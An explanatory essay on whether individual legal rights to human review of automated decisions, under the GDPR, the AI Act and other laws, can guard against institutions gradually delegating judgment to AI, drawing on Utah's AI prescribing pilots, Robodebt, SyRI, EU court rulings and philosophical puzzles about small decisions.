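# Individual rights to human review and the cumulative delegation of judgment to AI

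## What a right to human review is, and what cumulative delegation means

A right to human review legally entitles a person to have an automated decision about them examined by a human who can change it. European countries, China and a number of African states have versions of this right, mostly in their laws on personal data. In recent years, some writers on AI have also described cumulative delegation, a gradual change in which institutions pass one kind of decision after another to software until people do little of the judging themselves. A right to human review may help the people who use it without protecting anyone against that wider change.

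Two imagined cases show how a country can honour every request for human review and still leave almost all its decisions to software. In the first, a woman applies for housing benefit, a program refuses her claim, and she asks for a human reviewer. An official sees that the program counted a one-off payment as regular income, and grants the benefit. The right has worked as intended. In the second, a whole country runs its benefits this way. Software decides a million claims a year and refuses 200,000 of them. Ten thousand people ask for a human reviewer, and all of them promptly get one with full power to overturn the result. The agency has honoured every request, but humans have judged only one claim in a hundred. The figures are invented, but they could arise without anyone breaking a rule.

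### Three forms of the right

Lawyers often speak more broadly of a "right to a human decision". *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), distinguishes three forms: the right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of machine decision-making in favour of a human, and to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decision. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany (2023) found a similar variety in existing laws and treaties, which frame the right as an appeal, an opt-out or a ban.

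Contesting happens after the machine has made a decision. In an example from *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025), a bank that rejects a loan application on its website might let the customer phone and ask for a human check. This form fits the definition of a right to human review most closely. Opting out happens beforehand, so the machine never decides that person's case.

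Unlike an appeal or an opt-out, exclusion applies without anyone having to ask for it. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the software build a queue of cases for human review but does not let it reject anyone on its own. This is a design rule, not a law, and it covers only rejections, but it applies even to applicants who would never have complained.

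According to *The right to human decision*, some form of the right has backing from the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay, and from political bodies with authority over most of the world's population. However, the paper is referring to AI ethics guidelines, which a refused applicant can seldom enforce in court. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* offered people an opt-out "where appropriate", but Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, describes that document as abandoned.

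Binding law is patchier and much older. Shany traces it to a 1978 French statute that barred officials and companies from relying on automated profiling alone for certain decisions about people. A 1995 EU directive adopted the idea, which is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. China passed its own version in 2021. The Malabo Convention, an African Union treaty on data protection, came into force in June 2023. The Council of Europe's equivalent, Convention 108+, was still seven ratifications short of coming into force that December.

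Some scholars doubt that the right deserves this success. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) found that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely and that none of four possible justifications supports a general right. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that it has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity. These criticisms mostly concern what the right does for its holder. Even a version that answered them all would not settle what happens in the country with a million claims.

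### Holder, trigger, object and remedy

A right of this sort has four parts. The holder is whoever can invoke it, and the trigger is the conditions that must be met before it arises. The object is what the right is about, and the remedy is what the holder can get. In the housing case, the holder is the applicant, the trigger is a refusal by software, the object is the decision on her claim, and the remedy is a fresh review by an official who can reverse that decision.

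Laws differ a lot over what triggers the right to human review. Under the GDPR, it arises only when a decision rests "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. The Malabo Convention adds that the processing must aim to evaluate aspects of someone's personality or life. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local councils, points out that human review plays two roles in British data protection law. It helps to settle whether a decision counts as solely automated, and the law may also require it afterwards. If a clerk looks over each result before it goes out, an agency can argue that the decision was never solely automated and that the applicant therefore has no right to invoke. It is hard to say how much checking should be enough to count.

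Canada avoids that problem. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the federal directive covers partial as well as full automation, even where an officer makes the final decision. The law firm Osler notes that departments must also give the people affected a way to challenge the result.

Remedies also vary. Under the GDPR, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, a person can in some cases obtain human intervention, state a point of view and contest the decision. Chinese law lets people demand an explanation and reject a decision that a company made solely by automated means. Convention 108+ requires less. The decision-maker must consider the person's views, but the clause does not specify that a human must do so. It is also not always clear what a remedy involves in practice. *Explainable AI Isn't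 Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) repeats a complaint by the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban that the GDPR barely spells out its right to contest.

The holder and the object, by contrast, hardly change from one text to the next. In the European, African and Chinese provisions alike, the holder is an individual and the object is a decision about that individual. None of them gives claimants as a body a say over how much of an agency's work software does. A right to human review in this sense is a case-by-case right: one person holds it, about one decision, and the most it can yield is a new or corrected decision in that case. (A right to exclude machines is the odd one out, since its object is a whole class of decisions.)

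Some laws instead impose a system-level duty, which is an obligation on the institution that applies whether or not anyone complains. For example, under Italy's 2025 AI law, quoted in Shany's 2025 paper, final responsibility for an administrative decision always lies with the public official. Whether this guarantees that humans will go on judging depends on what judging means.

### Making a decision and exercising judgment

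In the legal sense, making a decision means settling what will happen, which requires authority and sometimes nothing else. Judgment means weighing reasons and reaching a conclusion one can answer for, rather than signing or announcing a result.

Judging and deciding often go together, but either can occur alone. An adviser who studies a file and writes a careful opinion judges the case but leaves the decision to someone else. An official who approves a list of recommendations without reading them has decided every case on the list without judging any. The Italian official could bear final responsibility for ten thousand outputs a year without weighing the reasons in any of them.

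"Answer for" is the demanding part of the definition. Besides taking the blame, it means explaining why a claim failed, hearing an objection, and checking whether the reasons still hold. Someone who has judged the claim can do this. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes how the legal duty to give reasons affects human decision-makers in particular. They care about their reputation and their colleagues' approval, and want to avoid being overturned by a reviewing body, so expecting to explain a decision makes them think more carefully before they make it. An official who passes on a program's statement of reasons, even a very good one, has not had to think the decision through in this way.

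In nominal review, a human approves the machine's output without independent judgment. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, offer a workable test for it, which is whether the person has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement needed to contest the output. By this test, judgment is a matter of degree. An official with twenty minutes and the full file exercises more judgment than one with forty seconds and a risk score, but there is no sharp line between them. *The right to human decision* makes a similar point about the distinction between "human" and "AI" decisions, and predicts that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further.

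This holds whether or not humans judge better than programs. When a program decides housing claims, officials have stopped judging those claims, even if the program is more accurate and consistent than any official.

### Cumulative delegation

Cumulative delegation is the transfer of judgment to AI through many separate steps, each acceptable alone, that together leave humans judging little.

The benefits agency might have got there in small steps. It began by buying software to spot incomplete forms. A few years later the program also flagged claims that looked fraudulent, and officials checked the flags. Then it recommended an outcome for every claim. Officials agreed with nearly all the recommendations, so the agency let the program approve straightforward cases by itself, and people got their money sooner. Later the agency let it refuse claims too, and promised human review to anyone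 who asked. Each change had a business case and a legal opinion behind it, and quite possibly made claimants happier, but no minister ever proposed that humans should stop judging benefit claims.

The most important condition here is that each step be acceptable alone, meaning that someone who examined it by ordinary standards, such as accuracy, cost, legality and fairness to the people affected, would find no good ground to object. If a step fails those standards, for example because the program wrongly refuses disabled applicants, that is an ordinary wrong with ordinary remedies. Cumulative delegation is the harder case in which no step fails. If something valuable has been lost, it is an aggregate loss that belongs to the whole pattern of decisions and need not appear in any one of them.

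"Judging little" is deliberately vague because any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But the agency clearly had human judgment at the start and has very little by the end, even if nobody can name the year in which it began to judge little.

That missing date separates cumulative delegation from one large handover. A statute that gave all benefit decisions to a machine from 1 January would have authors, a debate and a vote, and opponents could challenge it in court. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the same contrast for gradual loss of control over AI in general, which has no single agent or defining event behind it.

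Automating a task also doesn't count as delegating judgment if the task only requires following a procedure correctly, with no reasons to weigh. Calculators took over long division and payroll programs took over adding up hours, but neither task involved judgment. The boundary is less clear in practice. Checking whether an applicant is over 65 needs no judgment, but checking whether two people live together as a couple can need a great deal, even though it may be a single tick-box on the same form.

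A more serious doubt is whether any of this is new. People have always handed judgment to officials, experts and markets, and few could check the reasoning of a surgeon or a central bank. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept this but argue that delegation to a doctor or lawyer is partial, open to challenge and subject to structures of accountability, whereas delegation to a language model may be total, opaque and without recourse. This answer applies better to someone using a chatbot alone than to a benefits agency, which remains liable for what its software does and may offer a good appeals process.

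Cumulative delegation to AI differs more plainly from delegation to institutions, because the judgment does not pass to other people. When a parliament delegates to officials, judgment moves from some humans to others, and the total amount of it in the society may even grow. Markets are a closer parallel, since nobody judges that the price of bread should be what it is. But that price still results from the judgments of buyers and bakers, who each weigh their own reasons.

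Cumulative delegation leaves some human judgment in place, because someone has to write the rules and choose what the system aims at. In *AllotNet*'s scheme, a human sets the weights that the model gives to different considerations. But this is a judgment about policy, made once by a few people, and it doesn't include asking whether the policy makes sense for a particular family. Those few people may not be public servants either. The South Centre's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Good Governance* (2026) warns that when governments run core functions on proprietary systems from abroad, effective authority can shift to private vendors beyond the reach of domestic oversight.

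It is uncertain how far the process has gone. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, who study individuals more than institutions, count something as AI delegation only when people use a system's output in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or independent thought. They find that most studies measure willingness or self-reported use, which is weaker evidence than observed reliance.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of where such a process might lead. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to run them. A ministry needs civil servants and a court needs judges, and what those people will and won't do keeps the institution roughly in line with what humans want. This second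 kind of control is easy to overlook because no society has yet been without it. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems can keep running while responding less and less to humans. Losing control of one system also weakens control of the others, since a state that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to heed their votes. In the extreme case, humans can no longer influence what happens to them, even though no AI has seized power.

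*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this type assume uninterrupted technological progress. Cumulative delegation requires much less progress, since a benefits agency could hand over most of its judging to software of today's quality. It also differs from gradual disempowerment in the loss it describes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop giving people what they want. Under cumulative delegation, the country with a million claims might still give its people exactly what they want, accurately and on time, but with almost nobody left who judges whether a claim is good.

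## The argument that individual rights cannot prevent a collective loss

In the country with a million benefit claims, the agency broke no rule, and humans still ended up judging only one claim in a hundred. A right to human review could not have stopped this, according to the following argument:

1. A right to human review arises when software makes a decision about one person, and only that person can invoke it.
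2. If the person succeeds, the remedy is a new or corrected decision in that one case.
3. The loss in cumulative delegation is an aggregate one, which lies in how little humans judge overall.
4. Such a pattern can arise while the institution respects everyone's right.
5. So the right does not protect people against the loss.

The first two premises describe the case-by-case right that most of these laws create. Premise 3 is easy to overstate, because the share of claims that humans judge is made up of individual cases, and every review raises it. But a claimant can demand only that an official look at her own file, not that officials look at some decent fraction of everyone else's.

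Most of the weight falls on premise 4, and a comparison between two imaginary countries is a good way to test it.

### Two countries with the same record

Suppose the country with a million claims is called Southland, and 2,000 of the 10,000 people who ask for a human reviewer there win. Its neighbour, Northland, has the same right to human review, the same program and the same numbers of claims, refusals, requests and wins. The only difference is that Southland's program automatically grants the 800,000 claims it does not refuse, while in Northland an official reads each of those claims before granting it.

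An inspector who saw only the records of every review request, response time and reversal could not tell the two countries apart. But humans judge 810,000 claims a year (81%) in Northland and 10,000 (1%) in Southland. Claimants get the same results in both countries, since Northland's officials happen to grant every claim the program would have granted. Perfect respect for the right is compatible with either figure, so it can't determine how much humans judge.

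This shows that the right guarantees nothing about the total, though the right may still affect it. The cost of reviews might deter an agency from automating in the first place, but it is unlikely to when it is so small compared with the salaries saved. An official who spends twenty minutes on each claim, eight hours a day for 220 days a year, gets through 5,280 claims. Southland would need about 190 such officials to judge all its claims, but only two to handle 10,000 reviews.

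The right to human review might even speed up delegation. An obvious objection to letting a program refuse claims is that it will refuse some of them wrongly. An agency can give the good answer that anyone refused may ask for a human to review the decision, but this also removes one of the better reasons not to delegate.

### Decisions about nobody in particular

Many public decisions are not about any particular individual, such as how to divide a housing budget between rent support and building, what counts as income, and which towns keep their benefits office. If a minister's staff ask an AI system to draft the budget, including a new definition of income, and then approve whatever it drafts, no claimant can ask for a human reviewer, because nobody has yet decided anything about her. If the housing program later refuses her claim under that definition, a reviewer can check whether the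 program applied it correctly, but normally has no power to ask whether the definition is sensible.

So a country could give every claimant a careful human review and still lose a large part of public judgment by handing its policy-making to software. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which proposes principles for governing with and over digital systems, points out that turning evidence into policy depends on a sense of timing, audience, feasibility and trust. Nobody can derive these from the evidence or write them down in advance as a procedure.

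The same paper contains the closest match in the literature to the five-step argument. In what they call the accumulation argument, Engin and colleagues claim that the effects of algorithmic systems build up over time in ways that no decision-maker intended and that individual challenges cannot address. They give three examples. A welfare system may disadvantage certain groups over many decisions, with the harm visible only in aggregate, even though each person affected could contest their own decision. A predictive policing system that keeps adjusting to its own outputs can entrench which neighbourhoods the police patrol. Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, can gradually narrow the information that democratic debate depends on. Every decision in these examples might meet the paper's standards of accountability even though the accumulated pattern meets none of them.

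The welfare and policing examples are not quite cases of cumulative delegation, because the pattern of decisions in each is an ordinary injustice to identifiable people, which statistics can expose and discrimination law may cover. The recommender example is closer, since no reader loses much from any one ranking. But all three concern bad effects of what the software decides, whereas cumulative delegation may cause a loss even if the software decides well and treats every group fairly.

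Elsewhere in the paper, Engin and colleagues make a claim that does cover this case. They write that a political community's capacity to understand, contest and shape the systems that govern it is a separate condition of legitimate government, which cannot be derived by adding up individual rights to contest. They state this more than they argue for it. The comparison of Northland and Southland offers some support, since adding up individual rights gives the same answer in both countries.

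The paper also gives an example of a pattern that nobody was in a position to see. A 2025 national study of generative AI in the Research Excellence Framework, which assesses research at British universities, found that institutions had adopted the technology separately and with little governance, and that no body was responsible for overseeing the combined effect of their choices across the sector.

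### Utah's prescribing pilots

Prescribing in Utah is an example of a series of reasonable steps. In December 2025 the state began a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that about 190 common drugs were eligible and that a human doctor still had to write the first prescription. The Utah Office of AI Policy's page on the agreement, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, also said that the AI would not issue new prescriptions.

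In October 2026 the state authorised a different company, Nolla Health, to do just that for acne. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the app can diagnose mild acne and prescribe a cream. Doctors gradually step back over three stages. In the first, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two doctors licensed in Utah must independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the app prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the cases afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, doctors check a monthly sample of at least 10%, along with every reported adverse event.

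The first stage covers 100 patients and the second up to 500, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). To move on, the app must agree with doctors 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. (The schedule in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) is slightly different, with one doctor at the first stage, daily reviews at the second and a weekly sample at the third.)

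All of this is hard to fault by ordinary standards. The app can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels from a fixed list, and it must turn away or refer children, pregnant women and anyone with severe acne. Patients who might have waited a long time for a dermatologist get treatment in minutes. They also get something very like a right to human review, more generous than most laws provide. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, a patient can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and can consult a doctor by video or phone for free. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a similar safeguard for Legion Health, another company with a renewal pilot, whose software must pass patients to a clinician if they ask.

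Yet if the acne pilot reaches its third stage, as many as nine in ten prescriptions may be issued without a doctor ever looking at them. Each will still carry a doctor's name, since the state requires a licensed physician to be the prescriber of record, so that doctor will have legally made the decision without judging the case. Doctors may hand over some of the judgment even earlier, while they still approve each prescription. When doctors were still approving every renewal in the Doctronic pilot, the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle told the trade publication Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work". The doctors had agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, which could mean that the software was good, that the doctors deferred to it, or both.

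One acne app is not a collective loss, but the worry is that repeating the method could lead to one. Suppose Utah ran 40 successful pilots of this kind, each covering 2% of the prescriptions written in the state, and all of them reached the sampling stage. Software would then write 80% of prescriptions. Doctors would write the other 20% and check another 8% after the fact, so 72% would involve no human judgment about the patient. These figures are invented, and nobody in Utah has proposed such a programme, but the office has no fixed end point. It excludes controlled substances and emergency care for now, and adds, "Nothing is excluded forever, but the evidence we require rises with the risk."

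The office collects evidence about each pilot separately. Companies report how often the AI and the doctors agree, how often the software refers a case to a human or hits a hard stop, and what users complain about. These numbers could stay excellent through all 40 pilots, but none of them measures how much of the state's prescribing still depends on a doctor's judgment. The office reports to the legislature every year on its findings and the agreements in force, so someone could in principle add them up.

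People have objected to the steps, which seems to count against the claim that each was acceptable. Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the state's medical board wanted the Doctronic pilot halted. The law professor Sara Gerke asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the acne app is a medical device that needs federal approval, and whether federal law lets anything but a human prescribe. Others were more favourable. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and of law, credited the Doctronic pilot with meaningful safeguards in a commentary summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

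The state says the board's concerns are about supervision, and Gerke's are about legality. If either objection is sound, the step has an ordinary fault that the state can correct, as it did when it made the Doctronic pilot harder to advance. The company originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total to move to the next phase, and it now needs 250 for each group of medicines. Once the state has corrected every such fault, the 40 pilots can go ahead.

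The state can also end an agreement at any time, and each agreement lasts at most 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions. Being able to reverse course matters a lot to how bad the result would be. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that people could lose meaningful agency through accumulated dependence, with no single decisive event. But they argue that delegation alone does not establish a permanent loss, because people may keep effective decision rights, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions able to change course. A state that still had all three after 40 pilots would have delegated a great deal of judgment but could take it back.

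### Can acceptable steps lead to a bad result?

A series of decisions can end badly even if none of them was bad. The economist Alfred Kahn gave a reason to think so in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". He had in mind the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, whose story Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way into town in all weathers. People drove, flew or took the bus when they could, the railway lost money, and in May 1959 it closed the line. The travellers were dismayed, but they had not been unreasonable to drive to work on sunny days, and the railway was not unreasonable to close a line that lost money.

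Kahn's explanation was that nobody had ever asked the travellers the large question. If a hundred customers each make a small choice, and the market combines those choices into one big result, it doesn't follow that they would have voted for that result. Claimants might each prefer a quick answer from a program, and patients a cream by the evening, without wanting a country in which officials and doctors hardly judge anything. They might also be happy with such a country, but Kahn's point is only that we can't tell from their small choices.

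In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit used a thought experiment called the Harmless Torturers to cast doubt on the idea that an act is innocent if its effect is too small to notice. In it, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and no single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer now makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought that they all still act wrongly, because an act that harms no one can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

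On this view, a ministry that hands one more kind of decision to software could be acting wrongly because of what the other ministries are doing. The comparison is harsh. The torturers know what their buttons do together, and their victims gain nothing, whereas the ministry may not know what the others are planning, and its claimants get their money sooner.

Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, published in 1990, involves only one person. The self-torturer wears a device with a thousand settings above zero, each delivering slightly more current than the last. Once a week he may move up one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never move back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so moving up always looks sensible. At the top he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to zero. Quinn's solution was to pick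 a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it, even though the next step will still look worth taking.

This is closer to the case of a single government that fully controls its agencies, which could reach a bad result without any failure of coordination. Utah's safety targets stop a pilot program from advancing if it misses them, but unlike Quinn's stopping point, they give the state no reason to stop while the results are good.

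A simple calculation supports the other side. Suppose that an agency takes 100 steps, that each brings a benefit worth 1, and that together they do society 150 worth of harm. The average harm is 1.5 per step, so at least one step must have done 1.5 or more, which outweighs its benefit. That step was a mistake, even if nobody could have identified it.

Shelly Kagan defended a conclusion of this sort in his 2011 paper "Do I Make a Difference?". If the victim is asked how he feels at every setting, his answer must change at some point, because he is comfortable at the lowest setting and in agony at the highest. Kagan took this to show that some single step makes a felt difference. Nobody knows beforehand which step it will be, but everyone who takes a step risks taking that one, and they can weigh the risk against what they stand to gain.

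Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that Kagan had not ruled out cases in which no step makes the difference. One problem is vagueness. If someone watches a man lose his hair one strand at a time and has to say after each strand whether he is bald, their answer will change at some point, but it doesn't follow that losing that strand made him bald. Nefsky also argued that even where one step does make the difference, the expected harm of a single act may be smaller than its benefit, so Kagan's weighing of risks need not always count against the act.

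"Judging little" is about as vague as "bald", which favours Nefsky's view. But each step in cumulative delegation is much bigger than the loss of a single hair. When the benefits agency let its program refuse claims, it changed 200,000 decisions a year at once, and anyone who cared about the total could have noticed and objected. So it would be too strong to say that nobody could have grounds for objecting to any of the steps. Still, each step passes the ordinary tests, which leave out the total.

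The argument about rights holds even if Kagan is correct and the agency's 61st step was the one that did the damage. A claimant whose case comes up just after that step has the same right to have an official look at her own file as a claimant whose case came up just before it. Neither can use that right to reverse the step.

### If everyone asked for a human

One objection is that everybody has the right, so if all of Southland's claimants used it, officials would have to judge every claim and the loss would disappear.

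They would first need a wider right. In Southland only a refusal triggers it, so if all 200,000 people whom the program refused asked for a review, humans would still judge just 20% of claims. The other 800,000 people got what they wanted. If the country extended the right to them too, someone who had just received her housing benefit could ask an official to reconsider it. She would risk losing the money, and would raise the share of claims that humans judge by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Like the Ithaca traveller on a sunny morning, she would have almost no effect on the collective outcome, but the traveller who took the train still got a journey out of it, while she would gain nothing from the review.

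A claimants' union could get around this by organising a mass request for human review. Fifty thousand requests in the same week would cause the agency real trouble and might force it to hire officials or rethink the program. The right would be useful to such a campaign, but it doesn't make people organise one. In the places that have kept count, only a small minority of people contest automated decisions.

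The objection is partly right. Premise 4 is only that the pattern *can* arise while the agency respects every right, and a population that wants human judgment enough to coordinate may well be able to prevent it. The objection also casts doubt on whether the result is a loss, since people who could have had a human and didn't ask for one perhaps didn't mind. Kahn's railway is a partial answer, because declining a review of one's own claim is not a vote on how the country should decide claims. But it is still some evidence, probably better than a philosopher's guess, of what people want.

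### When one lawsuit brings down a system

Premise 2 also looks doubtful as a description of how law works, because one person's case can change the outcome for everyone. In November 2019 Deanna Amato won a case in Australia's Federal Court against a debt the government had claimed from her under the scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and treated any mismatch with the income the person had reported as a sign of overpaid benefits. This method is badly inaccurate for anyone with irregular work. The government conceded that such an average could not by itself prove that Amato owed anything. Hundreds of thousands of other debts had the same flaw, and in 2020 the government promised to repay about A$721 million.

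In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague went further and ruled on a whole system. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined data from many government databases to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Several civil society groups and a trade union federation sued the Dutch state over it. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, largely because nobody outside the government could see or check how the system worked. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

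Neither of these successes rested on a right to human review. Amato relied on a court's ordinary power to decide whether the government had acted lawfully, and the Dutch groups relied on privacy. Earlier challenges to Robodebt had given individuals the remedy they were entitled to without stopping the system. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, set aside several of the debts because averaging could not prove them. The department did not appeal, and it kept sending debt notices. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court before Amato did, but the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. Engin and colleagues note that officials had progressively removed human review from the scheme, and that it took a royal commission, which reported in 2023, to establish who was accountable.

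Both systems also had a legal fault that a court could identify. If the Australian department had used accurate payroll figures for every fortnight, under a statute that allowed it, and the figures had shown that Amato owed the money, she would have had no case. Software would still have raised just as many debts without a human looking at them. The Dutch court accepted that a government may use new technology to fight fraud, so a more open and limited successor to SyRI might have survived. Premise 2 therefore needs correcting to allow that litigation can rescue people from a pattern of unlawful decisions, sometimes on an enormous scale, though it offers much less help against a pattern of lawful ones.

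### A right that works as a ban

Some rights bind an agency even if no claimant notices a violation or complains. If the law forbids an agency to decide claims by software alone, the agency breaks the law as soon as it does so. Premise 1 is then false. Southland's program could not lawfully grant 800,000 claims by itself, and a regulator could step in without finding an unhappy claimant, which would be difficult when everyone had been paid.

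This objection preserves more of the case for individual rights than the other two do. It shows that the argument works against rights that a person has to invoke, but not against everything that lawyers call a right to a human decision. A ban of this type imposes a system-level duty, even if the statute words it as an individual's right.

How much human judgment the ban preserves depends on what the law counts as human involvement. An official who spends forty seconds approving each of the program's recommendations can get through 720 a day, or 158,400 a year. If the law accepts that as human involvement, Southland could comply with seven officials for all its claims, whereas real judgment, at twenty minutes a claim, would take 190.

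Exceptions can make a ban ineffective as well. If the ban doesn't apply when a person consents, an agency can offer an answer today to those who tick a box and in six weeks to those who don't, and most people will sensibly tick it. A ban that covers only decisions about individuals also doesn't apply to setting the budget or defining income. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a ban of this kind or a right that people have to invoke.

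## Individual rights and system duties in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, but the EU's highest court treats it as a ban. Its first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni argued in 2021 that this is a right to object, which would let a company leave such decisions to software until somebody objected. Europe's data protection authorities had taken the opposite view in their 2018 guidelines, under which a company breaks the law as soon as software makes such a decision alone, unless an exception applies.

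The wording of Article 22 and its position in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights support Tosoni's reading. The exception for explicit consent supports the opposite reading, because a company would hardly need a person's explicit consent to a fully automated decision if silence were enough. In December 2023 the Court of Justice sided with the authorities and described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if no individual invokes it.

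Article 22 is therefore the kind of ban to which the first premise of the argument against individual rights does not apply. A data protection authority can fine a company that violates the ban up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban's effect depends on the rest of the article.

### What the ban covers

If any human involvement were enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated, the ban would be trivial to avoid. Under the 2018 guidelines, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls this a "meaningfulness qualifier". In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had shut drivers out of their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed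 the cases, but the court found their part in the decisions little more than symbolic. The legal scholar Biber, who cites the Amsterdam rulings, argues that meaningful human participation is necessary because these systems always combine people and technology.

Southland's seven officials, approving a claim every forty seconds, would probably fail this test. It is less clear who would pass, because the GDPR sets no minimum review time. A high rate of agreement with the program doesn't settle whether a reviewer passes either, just as it didn't for the doctors in Utah's Doctronic pilot.

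A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status. The guidelines give the grant or denial of housing benefit as an example, so the ban covers favorable decisions as well as unfavorable ones. This matters a great deal in Southland, where the program grants 800,000 claims a year that nobody would appeal. "Similarly significant" effects are vaguer. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online loan application and recruitment without human intervention. The article does not cover budgets or definitions of income.

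### Three exceptions

A company or agency may leave a decision entirely to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The GDPR's right to human review applies under the contract and consent exceptions to the ban on solely automated decisions. In these cases, review again depends on whether people ask for it.

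Public agencies will mostly rely on the second exception, for which Article 22 guarantees less. The authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the article doesn't list them. The preamble mentions human intervention but isn't binding by itself. A person who is refused housing benefit by a program therefore has a right to a human reviewer only if national law provides it.

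Under the second exception, Southland could also make its system lawful with a single statute. Parliament would at least have to vote on it, which it did not do when the agency moved from flagging suspicious claims to refusing them. But a vote on one benefit is still a small decision, and the clause might be deep in a long bill about something else.

### Two judgments on credit scores

The court's remark about a prohibition came in a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21), a German company that sells credit scores on tens of millions of people. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, and it gave her only a general outline, partly on the grounds that the bank had made the decision. If that was right, she had no way to get a fuller explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score worked.

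The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. An agency whose officials nearly always follow a program's output can therefore no longer escape Article 22 by calling that output advice. The ruling also allows a regulator to act against one scoring company instead of hundreds of banks.

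However, the ruling depends on how strongly people rely on the score, and a lender can respond by adding other factors or a more thorough human check. If the check is real, the ruling has added some human judgment, but someone has to prove when it isn't, which is difficult from outside the lender.

In the second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her a poor credit risk. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the explanation could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the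 information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

This makes the right to contest much more useful, since it is hard to challenge a score without knowing its basis. But a customer who wins her case gets an explanation only of her own result. She doesn't learn how many other customers the program assessed, or whether a human looked at any of them.

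### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on organisations whether or not anyone complains. The most demanding duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for scoring credit, screening job applicants and assessing entitlement to public benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, people must be able to step in but need not look at each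 result. A system that decides a million claims could therefore meet this standard even if its overseers read very few of them.

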